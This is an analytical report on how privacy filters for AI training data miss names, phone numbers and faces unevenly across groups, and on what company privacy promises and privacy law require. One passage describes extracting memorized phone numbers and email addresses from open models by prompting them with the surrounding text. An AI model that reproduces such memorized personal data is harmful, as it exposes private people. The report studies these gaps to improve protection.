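The model found 155 of 179 name words, a recall of 87%. The 24 misses were concentrated in 13 reports. If the misses had been independent and every report had contained the average number of name words, about 30% of the reports with names would have leaked at least one. Most of the misses were initials and other short items of up to three characters. The model found 75% of these, compared with 94% of longer words. A version trained only on American hospital notes found 21% of the short items.

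An expert on the team then judged how much each leak mattered. One report exposed a name that would probably identify the person directly, two exposed a name that might do so together with other details, and ten exposed nothing useful for identification. In three of the 13, the exposed "name" may not have been a real name, such as "Person A". The model removed clinically relevant information from only about one report in 160.

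The one full name that the model missed was of Indian origin. The paper prints it as Ramesh Patel, a stand-in like all the names in its examples. When the researchers put other names in the same report, the model caught the stand-in, two mixtures of it with the real name, and Jane Smith, but it removed only "Smith" from John Smith. It caught the real name in a different report. The miss therefore came from a combination of the name and the words around it. Meldau and colleagues say that their data cannot settle whether the model misses Indian names more often, since one case is not enough to show this.

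The researchers do identify one way such a gap could arise. Names are so rare in these reports that they used software to find training examples, and part of that search started from a list of common first and last names. Names the software did not recognize were less likely to end up in the training set, and the researchers warn that the model may therefore do worse on them.

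## What do uneven filters leave in AI training data?

A prosecutor's office or a hospital can ask someone to read a redacted document before releasing it. Nobody can read the trillions of words in a language model's training data, so developers rely on software alone. That software is usually simpler than the police and medical tools. The filters for most public text datasets use patterns to find email addresses and a few kinds of number, and leave everyone's name in. The types of information a filter looks for therefore matter more here than how well it recognizes different people's names.

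Suppose the secretary of a football club in Ohio puts her name, email address and phone number on the club's website, and the secretary of a club in Lagos does the same. A typical filter replaces both email addresses and leaves both names. If it handles phone numbers, it probably replaces the Ohio number and leaves the Lagos one, because its pattern is written for North American numbers.

### Patterns for addresses and numbers

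In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe building a public collection of three trillion tokens of English text. Their filter searches each web page for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. It replaces each match with a marker for its type if a page has up to five, and deletes the page if there are more. Because Reddit posts are short, the filter deletes any post with even one match. It replaced items in 0.02% of web pages and deleted 0.001%, too few to affect the models that the researchers trained on the filtered text.

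Other builders made different choices. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a larger English collection, and *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts FineWeb's processing to other languages. *GlotCC* (2024) focuses on minority languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) presents the training text of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model, and *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed German text. The table lists the personal data that each project removes.

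| Dataset | Languages | Personal data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | English | Email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers |
| FineWeb | English | Email addresses, public IP addresses |
| FineWeb2 | 1,811 | Email addresses, public IP addresses |
| GlotCC | Many, including minority languages | Email addresses, public IP addresses |
| ROOTS | 46 | Items that fit patterns, such as social security numbers, in one web source |
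| Apertus | 1,811 | Email addresses, IP addresses, IBAN bank account numbers |
| German Commons | German | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit card numbers, IBANs, web addresses |

According to *BLOOM* (2022), the ROOTS builders redacted personal information only in the text from OSCAR, a web collection they considered the greatest privacy risk. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain in that dataset and mentions a form for removal requests. People can use the form only if they know their details are in the dataset.

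The builders' accounts of these steps give no recall figures by language or group. Researchers who check such patterns usually measure precision instead. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) explain that finding what a pattern missed would mean reading an enormous number of documents, and hiring enough annotators would expose the personal data to all of them.

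Even the precision of the search patterns is uncertain. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that the Pile, a public text collection, contains about 38 million phone numbers, and reports that 65% of its phone-number matches there were correct. Subramani and colleagues tested the same patterns on the Pile and found a precision close to zero. Using stricter patterns of their own, they estimated that it contains about 0.3 million North American phone numbers.

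Email and IP addresses look much the same everywhere, so the patterns for them probably protect speakers of different languages about equally. Phone number formats vary by country. According to Subramani and colleagues, Dolma uses the patterns from the 2023 study, which describe US numbers, but people in Nigeria, India and Britain also write web pages in English. The older patterns may catch some foreign numbers by accident, because they can match the first ten digits of a longer number. The stricter patterns make fewer mistakes, but they probably protect people elsewhere even less, because they reject longer numbers and check that the area code exists in North America.

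Apertus has a similar gap for bank accounts. Its filter searches for IBANs, which European countries use but the United States, India and Nigeria do not, so it covers a German's account number but not an Indian's. The filter patterns make clear which groups are less protected, but only a test could show how many people these gaps affect.

GlotCC leaves phone numbers in because the available patterns flagged too many other numbers. Apertus removes no personal data from mathematics and code for the same reason.

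Builders can also drop whole websites. Apertus's builders excluded sites whose owners had, by January 2025, told AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They checked the million English sites and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text. A small site in Hausa or Luganda is unlikely to rank that high, so the builders may never see its owner's refusal. This method also protects people only if the site's owner objects, so people whose details appear on someone else's site can't use it to opt out themselves.

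### Why names stay in the text

Names are the most common kind of personal data on the web. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which names made up 97.3% of the items that Presidio flagged in C4, a web collection, and 96.1% in the Pile. Many of those flags may have been wrong, given how much Presidio over-redacts. When Minamoto and colleagues ran a Japanese name detector on 2.61 million web texts, it found names in 1.06 million of them, about 41%.

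Dataset builders usually say they leave names in because detecting them takes too much computing. Soldaini and colleagues call tools like Presidio impractical at Dolma's size, and Subramani and colleagues call them infeasibly slow. Yashwant and colleagues measured how fast tool designs that include a language-processing model handle résumés. At those speeds, one processor would need roughly two to five years for Dolma's 4.4 billion documents, but a machine with 192 processors would need three to ten days. The work could take longer in practice, because web pages may be longer than those résumés and builders start with far more text than they keep. Still, a well-funded developer could probably afford it, so cost does not fully explain why names stay in.

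Removing names would also damage the data. A model that never saw a name could not learn who discovered radium, and software has trouble telling a scientist's name from a private person's. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language resources, describes a trade-off between removing personal data and the quality of the resulting model, and its builders replaced only the 16 types of personal data that pattern matching could find. The German Commons builders used Presidio but did not remove names.

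Some projects use models to find personal data. Minamoto and colleagues report that the builders of Common Corpus, another large open collection, replaced the personal data that Presidio and some extra patterns found. If names were among the data replaced, the dataset probably protects names unevenly, since Presidio missed African names much more often than names from the Americas in Ji and colleagues' student essays. This inference is based on different text, not on a count of the names left in Common Corpus. Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, uses a language model to filter some parts of the data, such as PDF documents.

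Minamoto and colleagues built a filter for details that Japanese law treats as especially sensitive, such as a named person's illness, ethnicity, beliefs or criminal record. Two small language models searched the texts in which the name detector had found a name, and a larger model checked the 2,373 that both had flagged. After this check and some manual correction, 1,216 remained. They then trained a much faster classifier on part of this set, which could process a whole collection.

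Their method can leave people unprotected in two ways. If the name detector misses the name in a text, the language models never see that text, so people with unfamiliar names may be missing from the training examples. The final classifier covers only medical history, disability and crime, because the researchers found too few examples of the other categories. They had 89 texts about race, 50 about beliefs and 65 about sexual orientation or gender identity. A developer who used this classifier could remove a page about someone's cancer and keep one about someone's ethnicity or sexuality.

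### The faces that CommonPool missed

Dataset builders have measured recall for face detection in images, but not in a way that settles whether it differs between groups. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) used the SCRFD detector to find faces to blur in CommonPool, the collection they built for *DataComp*. They checked 3,293 random images by hand. Among images with clearly visible faces, SCRFD found all of those faces in 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition. At least one visible face therefore stayed unblurred in almost one in ten of these images.

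Gadre and colleagues also tested SCRFD for bias on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age, and it found the central face in every image. This is weak evidence of equal protection, because a face is easy to detect when the picture is centred on it. OpenCV's older detector also did well on posed photos, despite its large gap by skin tone at the kiosk. To save computing time, they shrank CommonPool's images to 224 by 224 pixels before detection, which makes small faces harder to find.

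The audit in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* counted faces this left visible. In April 2025, its researchers tried to download a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries, but about a fifth of the images were no longer available. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 of the images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had not. They looked at all of these and confirmed real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms.

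Those 854 images are 0.85% of the sample, which implies about 109 million in the full collection, with a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out faces that both detectors missed and roughly 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more.

Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognize, but others were large and clear. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name in the caption or the picture, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. If the sample is representative, the full collection has about six million images of children whose faces the software did not blur.

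The audit compared samples of 400 single-face images in which SCRFD had detected the face and 400 in which it had missed it. On average, the missed faces were about 30% as large as the detected ones and had darker pixels. Rekognition classified 33% of the missed faces as female, compared with 42% of the detected faces, and estimated an average age of 26 for the missed faces and 34 for the detected ones. The audit did not compare races or skin tones.

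These results suggest that the filter protects some groups less, but they cannot show why. Dark pixels may come from dark skin or from a dim room. The researchers also compared one characteristic at a time, so face size could account for some of the other differences. They warn that Rekognition's estimates of age and gender may be biased, and the estimates are probably less accurate for tiny faces. In a better test, people would label the skin tone of missed and detected faces of similar size.

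The researchers also found 142 entries that gave someone's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation, which could make exposure especially harmful. Of these, 139 showed a face, and 20 of the 139 (14%) had no box, so the software would not blur them. Blurring the other 119 does not help much, because Gadre and colleagues left personal data, including the names, in the captions.

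The search probably missed some of these entries because the researchers used Presidio to find names and searched only in English. The audit may therefore undercount the same people whose names other tools miss.

Anyone who downloads CommonPool can turn off the blurring, and the published face bounding boxes make the faces easier to extract. Blurring may also protect people unequally, since *Fairly Private* found larger gaps by race and gender with blurring than with pixelation.

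### Swapping faces instead of blurring them

Blurring also leaves the mix of people in a dataset unchanged. In COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, 69.2% of the training set is male, according to *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022). *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection* (He, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether face replacement could both hide people's identities and balance the data.

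Their software found each face with the MTCNN detector and took a reference photo from a collection labelled by gender and race. An image generator then produced a face with the original expression and the reference person's skin and hair colour, and the software pasted it into the picture. By choosing the reference photos, the researchers could make every face a white man's, for example, or balance the faces by gender and race. They compared these versions with one in which they blurred the faces and randomly shifted their colour.

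An object detector trained on the original images scored 37.9 out of 100 for average precision when tested on unaltered photos. Training the same detector on images with blurred faces gave a score of 37.8, and balanced faces gave 38.0. Deleting every image with a detected face lowered the score to 36.5. Real faces are therefore unnecessary for training an object detector, but the photos that contain them are useful.

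The evidence that balancing reduces bias is much weaker. Scores hardly changed on a test of whether a model associates, for example, men with science and women with the arts. A model with random settings also appeared significantly biased, so the test may not work. A simple classifier could still tell men from women using the trained detectors' internal representations. On one test set, it was right 80.6% of the time with the original images, 80.3% with blurred faces and 80.7% with balanced ones. He and colleagues think hair and bodies reveal gender.

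Swapping could protect privacy better than blurring in one way. A missed face is obvious among blurred faces but may pass for a generated one among swapped faces, much as a missed name can go unnoticed among fake names. However, He and colleagues suspect that their models learned to recognize flaws around the swapped faces, and an attacker's software could do the same. Both methods rely on MTCNN to detect faces, and the experiment did not measure whose faces it missed. If it misses dark-skinned faces more often, more of those people's real faces will stay in the data, however well balanced the generated faces are.

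### From a missed item to a leak

A phone number that a filter misses harms someone only if a person finds it in the training set, or if a model memorizes it and reproduces it for a user. Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, had memorized 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each item and had it continue with the most likely next token at each step.

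The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 66 of the 483 items exactly (13.6%), including 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 13. The share rose with model size, although the two largest models reproduced equal shares of the email and IP addresses. Both the largest and smallest models are very small by 2026 standards.

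Partial leaks were more common than complete ones. The models were about five times as likely to give a correct area code as a full phone number, and an area code can reveal where someone lives. Even with only ten tokens of context, the largest model's output matched about a third of the characters in the average item.

An attacker who has the page around an email address usually has the address too, so these figures measure what a model has stored more than what a stranger could extract from it. But researchers have extracted personal data from ChatGPT without seeing its training set, according to the CommonPool audit.

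The study cannot show how much risk uneven filters create. Every item in it came from the researchers' own patterns, so the test contains no personal names and no phone numbers from Lagos or London, which are the items that pattern filters leave behind. The researchers broke down their results by item type, model size, training length and prompt length, but not by language or by how rare the person's name was.

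Rarity in training data could raise or lower a person's privacy risk. Earlier research that Subramani and colleagues cite found that models more readily memorize text that appears often, which would put people with many online mentions at greater risk than people with few. But a model asked about John Smith may mix up hundreds of people, while a question about someone with a unique name can only draw on text about her. Researchers could separate these effects by adding invented people with common and rare names to a training set, mentioning each the same number of times, and then asking the model for their phone numbers.

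Partial filtering may increase the privacy risk for people whose data it misses. The CommonPool audit cites research suggesting that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorize what is left. If this effect is large, a developer who improves a filter only for American phone numbers would increase the risk to everyone else.

Some defences do not depend on finding personal data. Apertus's builders used a training method called the goldfish loss, which ignores about 2% of tokens when it scores the model's predictions:

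loss = −(1 / number of tokens kept) × sum over kept tokens of log P(token | the text before it)

The model isn't trained to predict the ignored tokens, so it should make mistakes at those points if it starts to reproduce a passage. The method treats American and Nigerian phone numbers alike, but it is better suited to long passages. If 2% of tokens are ignored at random, a 200-token passage has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of including at least one, while a ten-token phone number has only an 18% chance.

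Researchers have made image generators reproduce more than a thousand training pictures almost exactly. Such a copy would show a blurred face if the software had blurred it before training, but could show the person if the detector had missed the face. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images.

### When filters delete too much

Filters can also remove too much text by or about some groups, so a model trained on the remaining text learns less about them. Patterns for detecting personal data are a minor cause, at least in Dolma, where they affected about one web page in 5,000. Dolma's toxicity filter removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text at the chosen threshold and would have removed 29% to 35% at a stricter one. These figures are for all writers combined.

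Soldaini and colleagues cite research showing that existing methods for detecting toxic language discriminate against minoritized groups. They also point out that filters for text "quality" reflect their designers' ideology. These findings come from other filters. They show that Dolma's filters could have the same problem, but not how much text any group loses.

Apertus's builders removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Each of those languages therefore lost the same share of its documents, even if one had much less toxic text than another. Within a language, most of the deleted pages could still come from one community, for example if the classifier mistakes discussions of racism for racism. The other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity filter.

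Filters for sensitive personal information carry a similar risk. When Minamoto and colleagues ran their classifiers on a large set of web texts, a smaller share of the flagged texts contained protected details than in earlier tests. Some flagged texts only discussed related subjects, such as medical care or welfare for disabled people. A developer who deleted everything the classifier flagged would protect some disabled people's medical details but also remove general writing about disability.

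## Do developers' privacy claims hold for every group?

Builders of open datasets publish their filters, so anyone can check that a pattern covers American phone numbers but not Nigerian ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not release the training data for their leading models, so outsiders have only the companies' own descriptions of how they protect the people in it.

In most of these descriptions, developers promise too little for a gap between groups to make their claims false. In a few, they promise that data will no longer identify a person, which can be true for most users but false for those whose names the software misses.

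### What the companies promise

OpenAI (2025) says it filters training data by excluding websites that mainly collect personal data, removing duplicate text, and then running a tool that masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. It called the tool Privacy Filter and gave the same name to a small model it released the following April.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its internal tool adapts to kinds of personal information it has never seen. In 2026 it wrote that the released model finds only the kinds it was trained to label, and may do worse on naming patterns that differ from its training data. Both statements could be true, since the internal tool may be a larger or better-trained model, but OpenAI's figures by language are for the released model.

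OpenAI is vaguer about particular models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, OpenAI mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". It used the same sentence about GPT-5. OpenAI does not name the process, the languages it covers or the share of names it finds, so a reader cannot tell whether the filter improved between the two models.

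OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its users' data. Its *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version dated May 18, states that it may de-identify personal data "so that it no longer identifies you". The company may then use the data for research and product development, or share it with others.

Anthropic treats web pages and users' chats differently. Its notice for people who do not use its products acknowledges that its training material will incidentally contain names, contact details and biographical information. The notice lists techniques that can make a model less likely to reproduce this material, such as removing duplicates and randomizing certain sequences, but none that removes names. The system card for Claude Fable 5 also mentions cleaning data through "deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how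 the company removes illegal content but does not mention filtering personal data. The EU's form has no question about such filtering, and OpenAI volunteered its sentence about it in answers to other questions.

According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, when users allow the company to train on their chats, it separates each chat from the user's ID and uses tools "to filter or obfuscate sensitive data".

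Google and Meta have published similar statements about their open models. In its 2025 model card for Gemma 3, Google wrote that it had used automated techniques to filter out certain personal information. In a 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta described filters that drop websites likely to contain a lot of personal information. The table compares the main statements.

| Statement | Promise | Method named | Figures by group or language |
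|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra summary | Less personal information in training data | "Advanced data filtering" | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 overview | Masks many kinds of personal information | Custom tool, after excluding some sites and duplicates | None |
| OpenAI, US privacy policy | Some data will no longer identify the user | None | None |
| OpenAI, released Privacy Filter | Helps with redaction, does not guarantee anonymity | Model that labels text | By language, not by ethnicity or gender |
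| Anthropic, notice on web data | Model less likely to reproduce training text | Removing duplicates, randomizing sequences | None |
| Anthropic, users' chats | Chats separated from user ID, sensitive data filtered or obscured | Tools based on its privacy research | None |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Certain personal information removed | "Automated techniques" | None |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Sites with much personal information dropped | Website filters | None |

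### What a gap does to each promise

Suppose a training set contains a million names, 900,000 from a majority group and 100,000 from a minority. A filter misses 2% of the majority's names and 20% of the minority's. It removes 96.2% of all the names, so the developer can truthfully claim to have reduced the personal information in its data. The claim is true even for the minority, since the filter removes 80% of its names. But 20,000 of the 38,000 remaining names are the minority's, so its share has risen from a tenth to more than half.

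A promise to reduce personal data is false for a group only if the filter removes none of that group's data. This can happen with fixed patterns, as with the Lagos club secretary's phone number. OpenAI's other statements are also compatible with almost any miss rate. In *Privacy that puts you in control*, OpenAI says it works to remove personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible". In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it promises "steps to reduce" the personal information in its training datasets. In *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, it acknowledges that some of the data may still include personal information.

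The promise that data "no longer identifies you" is different because it concerns one person. Suppose a woman called An lets a company train on her chats, and in one of them she gives her full name and describes her divorce. The company unlinks the chat from her account and runs a filter, but the filter does not recognize "An" as a name. The company then labels the chat de-identified, though it still contains her name.

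Under OpenAI's May 2026 policy, that label would limit An's right to delete the chat. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but not if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. If An deletes the chat, the company can therefore keep a copy with her name in it. The same exception does much less harm to a user whose name the filter caught. OpenAI also promises not to try to re-identify the data, but that doesn't help An, because the chat still contains her name.

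How often this happens is unknown. OpenAI does not explain in the policy how it de-identifies chats, and the version of Privacy Filter it uses internally may catch more names than the public one.

Separating a chat from an account is not enough to de-identify it. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies, compared the versions of Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in January and July 2026. In both, Anthropic says that it separates chats flagged for possible violations from the user's ID before training safety systems on them, but that it may re-identify them to enforce its rules, so it must keep some way of tracing them to the user. The July version added a promise not to re-identify de-identified data, except as the law permits.

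Removing user IDs should work equally well for everyone, because the company's own system supplies the IDs. But finding the names that people typed can work better for some groups than for others. This step matters most for the people whom users write about, such as a colleague or a former husband, because they may have no account and so only the name filter protects them.

Companies rarely promise anonymity. OpenAI warns customers not to base a "blanket anonymization claim" on Privacy Filter. In its notice on web data, however, Anthropic undertakes to destroy, erase or anonymize personal data it no longer needs. Uneven protection across groups would undermine a claim of anonymity more than other privacy claims, because data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify any of the people in it. Even a tool that caught every name would not guarantee anonymity for members of small groups,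 because other details can identify them.

### Do other safeguards protect the people a filter misses?

Developers can reply that they do not rely on filtering alone. Before a chatbot can give a stranger a phone number that the filter missed, the model has to memorize the number, someone has to prompt it in the right way, and the model has to answer instead of refusing. OpenAI recommends using Privacy Filter as one of several layers and lists its own safeguards at each stage of development.

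This reply has force, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes:

chance of exposure = chance that the filter misses an item × chance that every other safeguard then fails

If a filter misses 2% of one group's names and 20% of another's, and later safeguards stop nine in ten of the missed names in both groups, the chances of exposure fall to 0.2% and 2%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 1.8, but the second group is still ten times as likely to be exposed. If the later safeguards stop nine in ten of the first group's missed names but only half of the second's, the second group's chance of exposure is 10%, or 50 times the first group's. The reply therefore depends on how well the later safeguards work for each group.

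Excluding websites and removing duplicates do not require software to recognize names, so they should not fail for the same reason as the filter, but they have other limits. OpenAI excludes "known sources" of personal data, and a list of such sites could easily include American people-search services and omit a Nigerian phone directory. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorize details that appear many times, but it doesn't help someone whose phone number appears once.

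Refusals are more likely to fail for the same people. Both companies train their models to withhold private information, and Anthropic's training principles favour the response with the least private information about others. But a model must first recognize that a request concerns a person, and several of the models that Pham and colleagues tested mistook the surname Adomite for a substance. A request for someone's home address makes it obvious that a person is involved, so refusals probably share only some of these failures. There may be no such clue when a user asks the model to continue a passage, which is how Subramani and colleagues got open models to reproduce phone numbers. Refusals also don't remove the information from the company's training data.

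People can ask OpenAI to remove their details, but they first have to know that ChatGPT reveals them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* asks for evidence such as web links and examples of the model's answers. The right to object also depends on where someone lives, since OpenAI offers it to people in "certain jurisdictions". Anthropic warns that such rights are limited and that acting on requests about its training data is complex.

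None of the statements in the table gives, for any group, the number of items that a filter missed but a later safeguard caught. The layers also do not prevent some privacy violations. In Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that AI models can violate privacy in ways that filters cannot detect. For example, a model could infer someone's religion or illness from details that no filter would flag.

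OpenAI's warnings also leave much of the testing to its customers. The company describes it as a potential misuse to rely on the filter's default settings without checking them on documents like the customer's own. A hospital that runs this check might find a gap in protection, but the patients in its records will probably never read the model card.

### When the law accepts an average

None of the main American and European privacy standards sets a maximum miss rate for redaction software or requires separate results for each group. They differ on whether a low average miss rate is enough.

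HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. One, called Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most dates and full-face photographs, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. The rule makes no allowance for missed identifiers, so even if a tool finds 99% of patients' names overall, the notes in which it missed one fail the standard.

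But Safe Harbor does little to protect small groups. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, because a patient from a small place is easier to identify. No similar rule covers a rare first language or ethnicity, and neither is on the list. A hospital could remove all 18 types of identifier and still release a note about the only Hmong speaker in the file.

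The second route, Expert Determination, can take such details into account. A qualified expert must conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and must document the reasons. US health officials have not defined "very small" with a number, so the result can depend on whether the expert looks at the average risk or the highest.

Suppose a file covers 1,010 patients. A thousand of them belong to groups of 100 with identical details, so a reader trying to identify one of them has a 1% chance of being right. Each of the other ten is the only speaker of a particular language, and a reader who knows that can identify them with certainty. The average risk is about 2% and the highest is 100%. An expert who considered only the average might approve the file. The European Medicines Agency recommends using the highest risk, with a limit of 9%, for the clinical trial reports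 it publishes.

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It does not normally cover health information that people give a chatbot on their own.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about a person who could be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. This test applies to each person separately, so if a tool misses one person's full name, that person's record can remain under the GDPR even if the tool removed thousands of other names.

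In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people in it. The ruling could help a company that shares well-redacted files, but not where a name was missed, since any recipient can read it.

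The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the same test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. A model that almost never reproduced American phone numbers but regularly reproduced Nigerian ones would therefore fail the test, even if its average rate were low.

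OpenAI does not need to pass this test to train its models, because it justifies its use of personal data by "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. The Board allows regulators to count safeguards such as masking in the company's favour. If masking works less well for some people, it should count for less in their case, although the Board did not address differences between groups in this way. OpenAI reports that it has completed a data protection impact assessment. That would be a natural place to record such a gap, but the GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments.

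The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

A tool's average performance may not be enough to support a privacy claim either. The FTC can find a claim deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and it judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. A promise to reduce personal information would be hard to challenge on these grounds, but a promise that data no longer identifies "you" is easier to challenge, particularly if the company knows its filter often misses certain names.

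California's privacy law defines de-identified data as information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer. A company must take reasonable measures to keep it that way and publicly commit not to re-identify it. The promises in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies closely follow this requirement. The word "reasonable" allows for some mistakes, but it is an open question whether it allows a miss rate ten times as high for one group as for another.

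In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition software that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian communities. The settlement barred the chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a software company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition had no gender or racial bias.

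Neither case involved redaction, but the IntelliVision case suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it promises equal protection without testing for it. None of the statements in the table makes that promise. The legal risk creates a poor incentive, because a company that neither measures a gap nor mentions equality makes fewer claims that a regulator could challenge.

### Measuring a gap can require sensitive data

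Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, describes a conflict between privacy and fairness in software that analyses images of people. People want to be "unseen" by AI, but they also don't want it to "mis-see" them. Making the software more accurate for everyone can require large, varied collections of photographs, and checking that they are varied requires labels such as race and gender, which are also sensitive.

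IBM ran into this conflict when it built Diversity in Faces, a collection of Creative Commons-licensed Flickr photographs intended to reduce bias in face analysis. The licences dealt with copyright, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to help train face recognition software. Some of them sued IBM, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the collection to make their own models fairer. IBM later announced that it was ending its face recognition programme, partly because of the controversy.

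IBM's researchers had no data on race, so they measured skin colour and facial proportions instead. Xiang objects that these measurements don't capture the social side of race and can be misused, as in the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

Gadre and colleagues checked CommonPool's face detector for bias using FairFace, a collection of pictures labeled by paid online workers. The workers guessed each person's race, gender and age, and pictures were discarded if no two workers agreed. Xiang warns that this could leave out many multiracial, non-binary and transgender people. The check may reveal little about how well the detector works for people who do not fit the categories neatly.

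Refusing to collect such data does not solve the problem. Lawyers often assume that a company holding less personal information has less opportunity to discriminate. Xiang replies that face recognition software was less accurate for minorities because its training data included too few of them, and police used it anyway. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid almost $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

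Xiang's argument is about images and applies less strongly to names. Mansfield and colleagues compared tools without learning the race of any private individual. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could run the same test on a text filter without collecting anything from their users. So privacy is a weak excuse for not publishing figures by group for names, though a better one for faces.

European law restricts collecting demographic labels for real people. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Guessing ethnicity from users' names may not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a protected characteristic indirectly.

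The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Most redaction tools probably fall outside this exception, because the Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, education and policing. Developers of text filters can also use the name-substitution test, so it is hard to argue that they need data on real people's ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models in its digital omnibus package of amendments. The change would help most with face-blurring tools, because testers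 of those tools have fewer substitutes for real people. The exception allows developers to look for bias but does not by itself require them to.

Developers can also test their tools on the faces of people who agree to take part, as Meta did for EgoBlur and Xiang later did for the Sony benchmark. Computer-generated faces don't require consent, but results on them may not carry over to images from real cameras.

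Xiang also discusses using a trusted third party. For redaction, a developer could send an outside organization a list of coded documents, marking those in which the tool missed a name. The organization, which would hold the ethnicity of the people named, would return only the miss rate for each group. It would have to withhold results for very small groups, because a rate based on one person reveals whether the tool missed that person's name. Withholding these results would also hide any gap in protection that affects those groups.

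Some institutions could run the test without sending data anywhere. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, and many hospitals already record their patients' names and ethnicity. A hospital could run the filter on its own notes, search the results for each patient's name, and publish the share of each ethnic group's notes that still contained the name. The search would miss nicknames, misspellings and the names of relatives, so it would understate the leaks. But it would measure any gap between groups in real documents, and no one would have to collect new sensitive data.
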